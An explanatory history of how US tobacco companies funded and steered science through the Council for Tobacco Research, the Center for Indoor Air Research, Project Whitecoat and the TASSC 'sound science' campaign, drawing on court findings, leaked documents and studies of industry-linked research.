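# Tobacco-funded science: the Council for Tobacco Research, Project Whitecoat and the "sound science" campaigns

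## How the Council for Tobacco Research chose and used academic research

The Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) was the joint research funder of the US cigarette makers. The companies founded it in 1954 as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), renamed it in 1964 and closed it under a legal settlement in 1998. It paid university and hospital scientists to do biomedical research, and the companies cited that spending as proof that they took the question of smoking and health seriously and that the question was still open. In the 1980s they extended the approach to secondhand smoke. CTR has since become the standard example of an industry using real science to delay regulation, and critics of technology companies now compare those companies' funding of universities to it. There is unusually extensive evidence about motive in the tobacco case because lawsuits made public the companies'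 private papers, which show what executives and lawyers wanted from the research.

### The Frank Statement

Doctors suspected that smoking caused lung cancer long before the tobacco companies organised a response. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published on the link in 1939, and that an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed it in 1950. The link reached a wide public in December 1952, when *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, printed an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, a group at the Sloan-Kettering hospital in New York painted mice with cigarette tar, and the mice developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor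 and Bruner, 2018) describes the newspaper frenzy that followed and the industry's panic in response. Its history draws heavily on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

On 14 December 1953 the heads of the biggest cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Braun and colleagues, John W. Hill, who ran the firm, convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it, and that they could use it to create doubt.

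Tobacco companies placed the "Frank Statement" in 448 newspapers in January 1954. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that it reached an estimated 43 million people. In it the companies asserted that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that nobody had proved cigarettes to be one. They added that the statistics against smoking could apply just as well to many other aspects of modern life. They promised to pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" and an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

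Some of that was defensible in 1954, if read literally. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal government's fraud case against the companies, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 and that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. She faulted the companies for denying a link in public while acknowledging it in their internal documents.

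The committee had little independence from the start. Hill & Knowlton ran it from an office one floor below its own in the Empire State Building. The scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a prominent geneticist. His associate director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* treats his hiring as a channel for passing on the sugar industry's methods. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The pamphlet stressed the studies that suited the industry and questioned the others.

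### Grants through the Scientific Advisory Board

CTR publicly funded research through a grant programme that looked much like those of other funders. Scientists applied, a Scientific Advisory Board rated the applications, and the scientific director decided which to fund and for how much. This account comes from the *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, testimony that the cigarette companies submitted in the government's case. McAllister joined CTR in 1983 and became its scientific director in 1991. The board's members were scientists, including Michael Brennan, a cancer specialist who headed the Michigan Cancer Foundation. CTR's stated policy, quoted in SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, assured grantees of "complete scientific freedom".

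*When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* (Wolinsky 1985) reported CTR's claim that it had spent $83 million on 865 projects at 279 medical schools, hospitals and research institutions. Its research funding had nearly doubled since 1980, to $9 million, while federal money was getting harder to win. CTR funded about 40% of its roughly 200 applicants a year, while many parts of the National Institutes of Health funded 20%. Its grantees worked at Harvard, Yale, Johns Hopkins and Berkeley, among other places, and Sheldon Sommers, then its scientific director, said that no university turned the money down any more. CTR's total research funding passed $300 million over about forty years, according to the industry's disclosures.

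Grantees generally had no complaints. Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist at the Kaiser Foundation Research Institute, told Wolinsky that his group had worried about interference but met none. The group published several studies that found harm from tobacco. There is no reason to doubt his account. The problem was the council's choice of which questions to fund.

In 1959 Little listed TIRC's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors, but did not include smoking. A 1958 document from the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers describes the board as supporting "almost without exception" projects without a direct bearing on smoking and lung cancer. Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, wrote in 1963 that most of the research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". TobaccoTactics reproduces both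 remarks.

Wolinsky's account is somewhat more favorable to CTR. He reported that most of its money over the years had gone to research on smoking and health, and that the share going to unrelated work had only recently reached about half. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as a smoking question. A study of how a cell turns cancerous, for example, is relevant to smoking in some sense but cannot help anyone decide whether to quit.

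Joanne Luoto, who directed the federal Office of Smoking and Health, thought that people who heard the industry was still paying for cancer research would not distinguish molecular biology from the basic question of whether smoking causes cancer, and would conclude that nobody had yet proved that it does. Joseph Cullen, deputy director of the National Cancer Institute, argued that the companies gained even from unfavourable results, because research always leads to more research, which let them keep saying that major questions were unanswered.

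The grants also linked CTR with respected scientists and institutions. It boasted of supporting the immunologist Baruj Benacerraf, whose research won a Nobel Prize. Many grantees combined CTR money with funds from federal agencies or the American Cancer Society, which Luoto called "buying legitimacy". It seems to have worked. The American Cancer Society had accused TIRC in 1958 of existing to deny and mislead, but in 1985 the society's head of press relations told Wolinsky, "They're legitimate."

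CTR's grantees also helped the industry by testifying before Congress. At least nine presented statements at a House subcommittee's hearings on cigarette warning labels in March 1983. One of them, Sommers, testified that nobody had scientifically established smoking as a cause of cancer, heart disease or emphysema. The physician Alan Blum and Wolinsky wrote that the Tobacco Institute, the industry's publicity arm, reported such researchers' views at length in a newspaper it sent to journalists and members of Congress. Few if any of those reports mentioned that CTR had paid the researchers.

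### Special Projects and the lawyers

The advisory board never controlled all of the money. The companies also paid through CTR for research called CTR Special Projects, which they chose with their lawyers and without the board's review.

Bero and colleagues (1995) gave the first detailed account of the lawyers' role in *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, using leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. Some came from an anonymous source, some from Congress and some from the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer. The memoranda showed that lawyers helped select the outside research the industry would fund, in sharp contrast with the industry's public description of its review process. Bero and colleagues concluded that scientific merit had played little part in the selection. The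 companies used the results to generate good publicity, to draw attention away from tobacco as a health danger and, sometimes covertly, to influence policy makers.

Those papers came mostly from one corporate family, so they could not by themselves show how the whole industry behaved. In the federal lawsuit, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* that industry lawyers routinely recommended projects, six cigarette companies approved the recommendations, and the lawyers then administered the work. After hearing both sides, Kessler also classified the Special Projects as joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers had directed. She discussed them in the same part of her opinion as a set of special accounts that the lawyers controlled and an activity she called "witness development".

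Witness development meant cultivating scientists who could testify for the industry. Kessler wrote, in a passage reprinted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, that the lawyers had supported such witnesses with research grants, "paid them enormous fees" and often hidden their ties to the industry. Judges and legislators would often not learn who had paid for part of a witness's published research.

One advantage of having lawyers manage biological research was secrecy. Communications between a client and a lawyer are normally privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit cannot demand them. The government alleged that the companies brought lawyers into scientific work partly to create that protection. Kessler wrote of "baseless assertions of the attorney client privilege".

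### How honest studies can mislead

A funder can do a lot of damage even when every scientist is honest. Weatherall and colleagues built a simulation to see how much an industry could mislead policy makers using only honest results. Its scientists choose between two actions, which can be thought of as medical treatments. Treatment A is familiar and works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Those who favour B try it a fixed number of times each round and share the results with their neighbours in a network. Everyone then updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Policy makers start out sceptical of B, run no experiments and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and passes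 on to the policy makers only those in which B did badly.

Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time. A study with ten trials will show fewer than five successes about 26% of the time. With a hundred trials, about 13% of studies will show fewer than fifty successes. With a thousand trials, less than 0.1% of studies will show fewer than 500.

If twenty honest laboratories each run a ten-trial study, around five of the studies will make B look worse than A. A reader who starts at even odds on whether B's true rate is 55% or 45% and reads all twenty studies will typically see 110 successes in 200 trials. By Bayes' rule, that reader should then be about 98% confident that B is better. A second reader who starts at the same odds but sees only the five unfavourable studies, each with four successes out of ten, should be only about 12% confident. A funder who publicises only those five studies has misled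 the second reader, even though nobody faked a number.

In the full simulation, policy makers hear from scientists directly as well as from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues found that under many settings the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. The propagandist was more successful when studies were small, when the effect being studied was small, and when policy makers consulted few scientists. Adding scientists often helped the propagandist too if policy makers still consulted the same number, because each new laboratory produced more results that were misleading by chance.

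In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs honest trials of its own but withholds any results that favour B. It does best by making each study as small as possible. If it runs 1,000 trials as separate studies, about 450 will be failures it can publish, whereas a single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and be of no use to it. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues think that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry work.

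The model fits CTR only loosely in places. Its simulated policy makers take the propagandist's reports at face value, whereas a wary official would discount them. Smoking also multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, a far larger difference than the model's 55 against 50, and in the model an effect that large leaves the propagandist very few misleading results to report. The three philosophers acknowledge that modelling alone cannot establish that the tobacco industry's campaign worked this way, and they base that claim on the model together with Oreskes and Conway's history.

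CTR's grants are better described as selective funding, which means paying for some questions or researchers and not others. Weatherall and colleagues call this "industrial selection", a term from earlier work by Bennett Holman and Bruner. The funder finds scientists whose existing methods or topics already suit it and gives them more money. Those scientists then publish more and train more students, so more of the literature suits the funder. Weatherall and colleagues give the tobacco example of Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work on asbestos the industry's committee supported. Hueper correctly argued that asbestos causes lung cancer, which gave cigarette makers another cause to name whenever somebody blamed cigarettes. Selective funding does not depend on small samples or misleading chance results, so it works even when the product's harm is large.

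### The companies' defence and the 2006 ruling

The government sued the major cigarette makers, CTR and the Tobacco Institute in September 1999, and the trial opened in September 2004 before Kessler, without a jury. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* collects papers from the case, but only the opinion and the final order carry the court's authority. The proposed findings of fact, which run to thousands of pages, are allegations written by the government's lawyers. The companies submitted McAllister's examination as part of their defence.

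The companies, through McAllister, defended CTR as a funder with qualified scientific directors and a board that judged applications on their merits. They argued that grantees could publish freely, that some had published findings linking smoking to disease or addiction, and that Surgeons General had cited CTR-funded work. McAllister had a personal interest, having spent 21 years at CTR and stayed on as its consultant. But Friedman had said much the same about free publication in 1985, when he was no longer a grantee.

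The quality of the studies CTR funded would go a long way towards answering the charge that it bought false results. Kessler's case against the companies was different. She found that they had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most, though not all, of the areas the government alleged, and she described TIRC as "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" built on the premise of independent research. Good papers are compatible with that finding. The companies even needed them for the scheme, since poor science from obscure laboratories would have reassured few people. A Surgeon General could cite a CTR-funded paper for what it established about cells or arteries while the companies cited CTR's existence as a reason to doubt the Surgeon General. The quality of the studies does much less to explain why the companies told the public that they were investigating cigarettes while their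 own lawyers were writing that most of the research did not test the question.

Kessler held the companies liable under the federal racketeering statute, in an opinion with more than 4,000 findings of fact. Public Citizen's *Read a federal judge's opinion in the government's RICO litigation* calls the companies' appeals "almost entirely unsuccessful". An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

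### How the files opened and CTR closed

The cigarette makers agreed to disband the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which ended lawsuits against them by US states. They also agreed to disband the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, through which they jointly funded research on indoor air. CTR stopped funding research in 1999 and kept a few staff until November 2004, largely to deal with its legal obligations.

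Leaks and litigation had meanwhile made the industry's internal documents public. The leaked Brown & Williamson papers came first. A suit by the state of Minnesota then produced a public depository of company documents, which holds copies of well over a million pages from CTR, according to McAllister's examination. Kessler's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required the main companies to keep their documents on searchable public websites until September 2016 and to add those they produced in later smoking cases. It also barred them from rebuilding CTR in form or function.

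The archive is incomplete, so although historians know a great deal about what the companies intended, they probably know less than the companies once had on paper. In 2004 the court imposed a $2.75 million sanction on Philip Morris because eleven of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve evidence. Kessler later wrote that industry lawyers had devised policies for destroying documents. The companies could also keep withholding papers they claimed were privileged, unless a court had overruled the claim.

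Individual companies kept funding research after the joint bodies closed. Philip Morris set up its own External Research Program. *10A.3 Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019) cites an analysis which found that the program's first round of grants focused on projects likely to support the company's aims. Braun and colleagues counted 413 articles with tobacco industry funding in 2021, up from 166 in 2009. China's state tobacco company was the largest sponsor, and most of the work was in fields such as chemistry and toxicology. Public health accounted for under 2% of the subject listings.

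## How tobacco companies funded and recruited scientists on secondhand smoke

By the 1970s cigarette makers also faced the question of whether secondhand smoke, the smoke people breathe in from others' tobacco, caused disease. Governments had mostly responded to the evidence on smoking with warnings, which left adults to decide whether to take the risk. A waiter or an office worker in a smoky room had made no such decision, so harm to non-smokers was a reason to ban smoking indoors, which was a new threat to sales.

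Indoor smoking bans hurt cigarette sales. An industry document in the State of Oklahoma's *Quotes from Internal Tobacco Industry Documents* reported that smokers under a total workplace ban consumed 11–15% less than average and quit at a rate 84% higher than average. Tina Walls, a Philip Morris vice-president, admitted in 1994 that economic arguments against bans had no credibility with the public because the industry's "dire predictions in the past rarely came true". That made scientific arguments more important. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes a 1978 report in which the Roper polling organisation advised the Tobacco Institute to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence that passive smoking is not harmful".

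In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published a study that followed non-smoking wives in Japan. According to Hong and Bero's *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, the wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of the wives of non-smokers, and the risk rose with the amount of smoke they were exposed to.

John Rupp, a Covington & Burling lawyer who advised the Tobacco Institute, listed the weaknesses of Hirayama's study in his testimony for the federal fraud case (US Department of Justice, *United States' Written Direct Examination of John P. Rupp*). Hirayama had asked about the husbands' smoking only once, at the start, and had not allowed for wives who smoked but said they did not. Another study that year, by Lawrence Garfinkel of the American Cancer Society, found no statistically significant link. These were fair criticisms, and Rupp noted that the Surgeon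 General's 1986 report had discussed many of them. But that report concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease, as did a National Academy of Sciences report the same year.

Rupp testified that the industry's concern about these studies was a "concern to know what the true facts were". That is hard to accept given how Philip Morris handled results from INBIFO, the German research institute it bought in 1970. Company executives in the United States decided which results to release. According to Bero, the unreleased work included evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

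The companies also tried to rebut Hirayama's study. Their main objection was misclassification. Some women who tell researchers that they have never smoked do smoke, or used to, and such women are more likely to have husbands who smoke. Cancers caused by their own smoking would then be wrongly attributed to their husbands' smoking. The size of this error depends on how many women misreport their smoking, and the companies paid for a study in Japan to find out.

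Japanese investigators were the named researchers, but Hong and Bero found from company documents that Covington & Burling managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it. An industry consultant who had helped review the design and interpret the data published the results in 1995 as sole author. The paper acknowledged tobacco company funding but not the role of the companies' lawyers and scientist. One of the Japanese investigators, E. Yano, had not known about the paper. He still had the original data, and in 2005 he reported that the published analysis had omitted results that did not support misclassification, and that the full data changed its conclusion.

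The true effect of secondhand smoke on lung cancer is also fairly small. A European study that the International Agency for Research on Cancer started in 1988 found a 16% higher risk among non-smokers married to smokers. With an effect of that size, many honest studies will find no effect by chance. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation does best under those conditions, so their model fits secondhand smoke much better than it fits smoking.

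### The Center for Indoor Air Research

Three companies considered using the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) as "a cover" for funding the Japanese study, but funded it directly instead. Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard had founded CIAR in 1988, and a Swedish tobacco company joined them in 1994. CIAR's stated mission was to sponsor "quality, objective research in indoor air issues", including secondhand smoke.

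Philip Morris also hoped that the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) would "isolate the anti-smoking forces by making the industry appear reasonable", according to a five-year plan from March 1988 quoted in SourceWatch's *880000 - 920000 Five Year Plan*. The *Comprehensive Public Smoking Program* (1988), an industry plan from that May for defeating laws restricting smoking, included CIAR along with lobbying, litigation and smokers' rights groups.

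A board of outside scientists reviewed the projects that CIAR called "peer-reviewed." CIAR's board of directors, made up of tobacco executives, approved "special-reviewed" projects, much as the companies and their lawyers had chosen the CTR Special Projects. From 1989 to 1993, CIAR awarded $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects and $4.0 million to special-reviewed ones.

In 1996, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the projects that outside scientists had reviewed with those that tobacco executives had approved. Bero later reported that 70% of the reviewed projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executives' projects dealt with secondhand smoke. Most of the executives' projects measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its effects on their health. Exposure studies suited the companies, which often argued that non-smokers inhaled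 too little smoke to be seriously harmed.

The executives clearly wanted research on secondhand smoke, but they mostly got it without outside review. The first figure is not very suspicious by itself, since a funder of indoor air research has many other pollutants to study, but it looks worse next to the second. Witnesses presented data from two of the special-reviewed projects at federal hearings on workplace air, and data from a third at a congressional hearing on smoking in aircraft. Six CIAR-funded researchers testified at government hearings, and all of them supported the industry's position.

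A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in at least one CIAR study. The study had concluded that good ventilation could keep a building's air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses cited it to argue against smoking restrictions. In an earlier CIAR study by the same organisation, the Tobacco Institute had chosen the sites where the researchers measured smoke.

### Project Whitecoat

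CIAR paid for studies, but Philip Morris also wanted scientists who would speak at conferences, write to journals and criticise other people's research. In the late 1980s it began to recruit them through lawyers, an effort it called Project Whitecoat. SourceWatch's *Whitecoat Project* quotes the aims as "resist and roll back smoking restrictions" and "restore smoker confidence".

A 1987 action plan for one of Philip Morris's overseas regions, quoted in SourceWatch's *Whitecoats*, called for independent scientists with good reputations, from the mainstream of science and not the "fringe". The company would sign them up as consultants, possibly through an intermediary, and give them grants for research on secondhand smoke. One purpose of the grants was to give the scientists "the required confidence in their own position".

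By November 1987, the recruiters' efforts were overlapping. Helmut Gaisch, who directed science for Philip Morris in Europe, sent Rupp a telex about a scientist in Brussels. Gaisch's people had already approached the man when someone called him from Washington, asked the same questions and offered him another contract, which made him uneasy. Gaisch reminded Rupp that he had shared his list of "whitecoats" to avoid double approaches. Landman reproduces the telex in *Organization of Contacts With Whitecoats*.

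On 17 February 1988, Philip Morris presented the scheme to the British cigarette companies in London and invited them to share the cost. Sharon Boyse of British American Tobacco, a competitor, wrote a note of the meeting for her colleagues. Her note is the best description of the method, and both SourceWatch's *WhiteCoats (SGDoc 1988)* and TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science* quote it.

According to Boyse, Philip Morris began by asking a couple of scientists in each country to list possible consultants. Ideally these would be Europeans with no previous connection to tobacco companies and no record on the main health question, since a record might cause "problems of attribution". The local scientists or the lawyers then contacted those listed and asked, without yet mentioning tobacco, whether they were interested in indoor air quality. They obtained CVs and dropped obvious "anti-smokers"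 and anyone with an "unsuitable background". Philip Morris's scientists would decide the general direction of research for those who remained, and lawyers would then filter out sensitive areas.

Boyse was reporting another company's presentation, but she had little reason to make it sound worse than it was, because her own employer was considering whether to join. She thought that involving outside lawyers so heavily in basic scientific matters was questionable and would frighten off some European scientists. She added that many scientists might find the first approach "somewhat less than honest".

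Covington & Burling handled the consultants once they had agreed. Payments generally went through the law firm, which a Philip Morris memo describes as a "legal buffer". Philip Morris's own science division had instructions to avoid direct involvement with the firm's consultants. The consultants received no retainer and earned money only when they worked. Several of them formed a consultancy called Associates for Research in Indoor Air, which had its own brochure and advised companies and governments. These arrangements meant that a consultant could say, more or less truthfully, that he did not work for a cigarette company.

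It is unclear when Philip Morris wrote its proposal for the project. TobaccoTactics dates it to 25 June 2002. SourceWatch dates a four-page Philip Morris document with much the same aims to 22 February 1988, five days after the London meeting. The proposal is almost certainly from around 1988, because newspapers were already writing about Project Whitecoat in 1998. The 2002 date probably belongs to a later copy.

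Steven Parrish, a senior Philip Morris executive, gave a more innocent account in a deposition. He described the project as an effort to find scientists who had already "expressed points of view" on secondhand smoke and would be willing to repeat them to regulators, legislators and the media. His account fits the screening of CVs, but it fits badly with Boyse's note, in which the ideal recruit had no record on the health question, and with the plan to give recruits grants so that they would feel confident in their position. Philip Morris may well have hired some people who already doubted the evidence and trained others who had never thought about it, but in either case the plan included concealing who was paying them.

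### What the consultants achieved

In 1990 Covington & Burling wrote Philip Morris a memo about the project's successes. The firm had an interest in making its consultants sound influential, and one of its most striking claims is doubtful. It wrote that one consultant was an editor of *The Lancet* and was continuing to publish reviews and editorials there on secondhand smoke. The Times' *Tobacco firm had secret army of scientists in smoke battle* (1998) reported the journal's response when the memo became public. Richard Horton, the journal's editor in 1998, said he knew of no such involvement and that its coverage at the time of the memo had emphasised the harm from passive smoking. His deputy said that neither he nor the other two editors of that time had dealt with Philip Morris or the law firm.

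The firm's claim to have a consultant advising a House of Commons committee was better founded. Roger Perry, an environmental scientist at Imperial College London, advised the environment committee, which published a report on indoor pollution in 1991. He reportedly told its members that he had worked for the tobacco industry, so he did not completely conceal the connection.

Another consultant was researching pet birds as a cause of lung cancer. Like Hueper's work on asbestos, this gave the industry another possible cause to point to. But two case-control studies published in the *BMJ* in 1996, one in Sweden and one in Missouri, found no link between keeping birds and lung cancer.

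The consultants also founded a learned society, Indoor Air International, with a newsletter and plans for a journal. Gaisch wrote that "no other resource" gave the industry similar access to scientists, governments and the people who set indoor air standards.

Tobacco companies relied heavily on conferences, because conference papers are easy to publish and look much like journal articles when cited. In a 1994 study, Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from eleven symposia on passive smoking with a random sample of 100 journal articles on the subject. They found that 46% of the symposium articles agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20% of the journal articles. Only 22% of the symposium articles disclosed their funding, compared with 60% of the journal articles. None of the symposia used peer review, and the industry or its affiliates had sponsored six of them.

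### The programme in Asia

Philip Morris and other companies ran similar programmes in Asia and Latin America. Barnoya and Glantz (2003) found that the companies included only countries where they expected restrictions on smoking. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* (Amul, Tan and van der Eijk, 2020) reports that the companies recruited researchers from Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines, and again paid them through Covington & Burling. The consultants attended at least 34 conferences from 1988 to 1990. The companies encouraged them to seek research assignments from government bodies to make the group more credible.

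The consultants adapted their arguments to the region. MacKenzie and Collin (2008), in *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, describe an emphasis on heat, humidity, incense smoke and indoor cooking over coal. Coal smoke is a serious pollutant, so a consultant could describe it accurately and still leave officials thinking that tobacco smoke hardly mattered.

Barnoya and Glantz conclude that the industry successfully avoided regulation of secondhand smoke in Europe, Asia and Latin America. Company documents cannot establish this, because they show what the companies tried to do, and sometimes what they believed they had achieved, but not what governments would have done otherwise. Thailand, by contrast, passed a comprehensive set of tobacco laws in 1992, while the programme was running, and became a leader in tobacco control among developing countries. MacKenzie and Collin found only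 one recognised Thai scientist among the programme's recruits.

Philip Morris kept trying to recruit scientists in Thailand. Its toxicologist Roger Walk built ties with the Chulabhorn Research Institute in Bangkok, a leading centre headed by a Thai princess, and by 1993 he was on its external advisory board. Walk wrote that the institute's main coordinator knew Philip Morris owned his laboratories, but that the other scientists there probably did not.

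### Industry ties and the conclusions of reviews

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) provides the best measurement of how industry ties affected the literature. Barnes and Bero chose review articles because busy officials and doctors often read them instead of the original studies. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings, and found 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. They assessed each review's conclusion, quality of methods, topic and year, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

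Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 written by authors with industry ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). No other characteristic that Barnes and Bero examined, including the quality of the review, predicted its conclusion.

The study's best-known number is an odds ratio of 88, which people often misread. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* said that industry-affiliated reviews were 88 times more likely to find no harm. They were about seven times as likely, at 94% compared with 13% for other reviews. The odds of a conclusion are the number of reviews that reached it divided by the number that did not. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for industry-affiliated reviews and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the others. The ratio of these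 odds is about 94, or 88 after adjusting for the reviews' other characteristics. The figure is also imprecise, because only two industry-affiliated reviews reached a different conclusion. If one more had, the unadjusted ratio would have been about 61.

Even a sevenfold difference is very large, but the study does not show what caused it. Industry money may have changed what authors concluded, or the industry may have sought out authors who had already reached that conclusion. Parrish's account and the removal of "anti-smokers" from the list of candidates both imply the second explanation. Barnes and Bero could not separate the two because they did not know what the same authors had thought before anybody paid them.

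Whether the 31 industry-affiliated reviews were sincere makes little difference to their effect on readers. An official who counted all the reviews would still have found that 39 of 106 concluded passive smoking was harmless, and would have had reason to think scientists were seriously divided. Without the industry-affiliated reviews, the count was 10 of 75. Few officials could have made that correction themselves, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding. The industry was again funding scientists selectively, this time those who summarise evidence rather than those who collect it.

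### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The Master Settlement Agreement that closed CIAR did not bind Philip Morris International, which now sells Philip Morris's brands outside the United States. In September 2017 the company launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged it nearly $1 billion. The foundation paid for research on quitting smoking and on "tobacco harm reduction", which largely means moving smokers to products that Philip Morris International also sells, such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco.

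*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) compared more than 700 items by and about the foundation and its grantees, collected over four years, with a list of methods that various industries have used to influence science, and found many matches. The funding agreement made the money conditional on work on harm reduction. A 2020 revision changed the agreement's description of the foundation from "free from influence" by the company to "free from improper influence". Several articles did not disclose the foundation's funding when they first appeared. One journal published nine papers by the foundation's staff and grantees in a special issue without declaring that its editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine. One grantee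 told a New Zealand parliamentary committee that studies had not proved that cigarette smoke in cars causes disease.

The foundation maintained that Philip Morris International's money had no effect on its research. It argued that funder and researchers had a "confluence" of interest, since both wanted less harm from tobacco. Its president at the time argued that nobody should shun research simply because of who paid for it. The claim of shared interest has some merit. If e-cigarettes are much less harmful than cigarettes, research that helps smokers switch could both save lives and make money for the company. Legg and colleagues took no position on whether the new products reduce harm.

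They worked mainly from public documents, so they also made no claim about what the foundation intended. Another weakness is that they looked for matches with a list of industry tactics but did not apply the list to any other funder. A charity with strong views about smoking would probably match some items too, since it would also fund a narrow range of questions and publicise the answers it liked. The undisclosed funding is harder to explain innocently.

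*Keep it a secret*, a 2024 analysis of leaked company papers, found that Philip Morris's Japanese affiliate paid a consultancy run by a University of Tokyo professor 3 million yen a month from 2014 to 2019. The consultancy profiled influential doctors and scientists and identified conferences that would accept industry content. Neither side has publicly acknowledged the contract.

The foundation and Philip Morris International ended their funding agreement in 2023, with a final grant from the company. In 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would no longer accept tobacco industry money.

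## How the "sound science" campaign tried to raise the standard of proof

In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a report that classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. The industry's consultants could dispute individual studies such as Hirayama's, but a federal agency's finding gave states, cities and employers official grounds for banning smoking indoors.

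In April 1991 the Tobacco Institute's executive committee approved a plan to prevent the release of the EPA's report, according to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*. The industry also sent the EPA so many comments that they probably delayed publication, in Bero's view. She adds that some of the criticisms were valid and that the EPA improved the report in response.

Within weeks, Philip Morris had set goals for 25 January 1993. The first, reproduced in *Indoor Air Quality*, was to intensify debate over the "quality/integrity" of the EPA's science, partly through conferences and think tank reports. DeSmog's *The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC)* quotes a February memo from Ellen Merlo, a senior vice-president, to the company's chief executive: "Our overriding objective is to discredit the EPA report." The company also wanted to keep states, cities and businesses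 from banning smoking.

### How APCO built TASSC

Merlo had hired APCO Associates, a Washington public relations firm. APCO warned her that the industry's own spokespeople were "not always credible or appropriate messengers", however strong their arguments, and proposed a national coalition against "junk science". SourceWatch's *Junk Science (Doc Index)* itemises the proposed budget of about $320,000 over six months: $25,000 a month for APCO, a total of $75,000 for the coalition's costs, and up to $95,000 for a survey, a research study and grassroots outreach.

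The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC) was a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent while hiding its main sponsor. According to Rampton and Stauber, in *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*, APCO chose a name similar to that of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It added "The" after noticing that the initials would otherwise be ASSC.

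TASSC campaigned on far more than tobacco. According to a Philip Morris strategy document, the EPA's credibility was "defeatable, but not on the basis of ETS alone", using the industry's abbreviation for secondhand smoke. The company wanted to unite all of the agency's enemies against it. TASSC therefore complained about the EPA's handling of asbestos, dioxin and radon, and many of its press releases never mentioned tobacco. Others linked tobacco to other disputes over science. One advertisement cited C. Everett Koop, the former Surgeon General, who thought that the apple pesticide Alar was harmless, and then listed secondhand smoke as another case of bad science. A casual reader could have thought Koop agreed about secondhand smoke, but he was one of its best-known critics.

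APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993), dated 15 October, is the clearest evidence of TASSC's purpose. One goal in the plan was to prepare a grassroots campaign "to assist Philip Morris with its issues nationally and in target states". APCO chose to launch outside Washington and New York, where it expected less cynical reporters and fewer organised opponents. Its first criterion for choosing cities was that they be in states where Philip Morris planned to be active in 1994. It looked for reporters who could file a story containing TASSC's "key messages". A six-city tour would cost $74,700.

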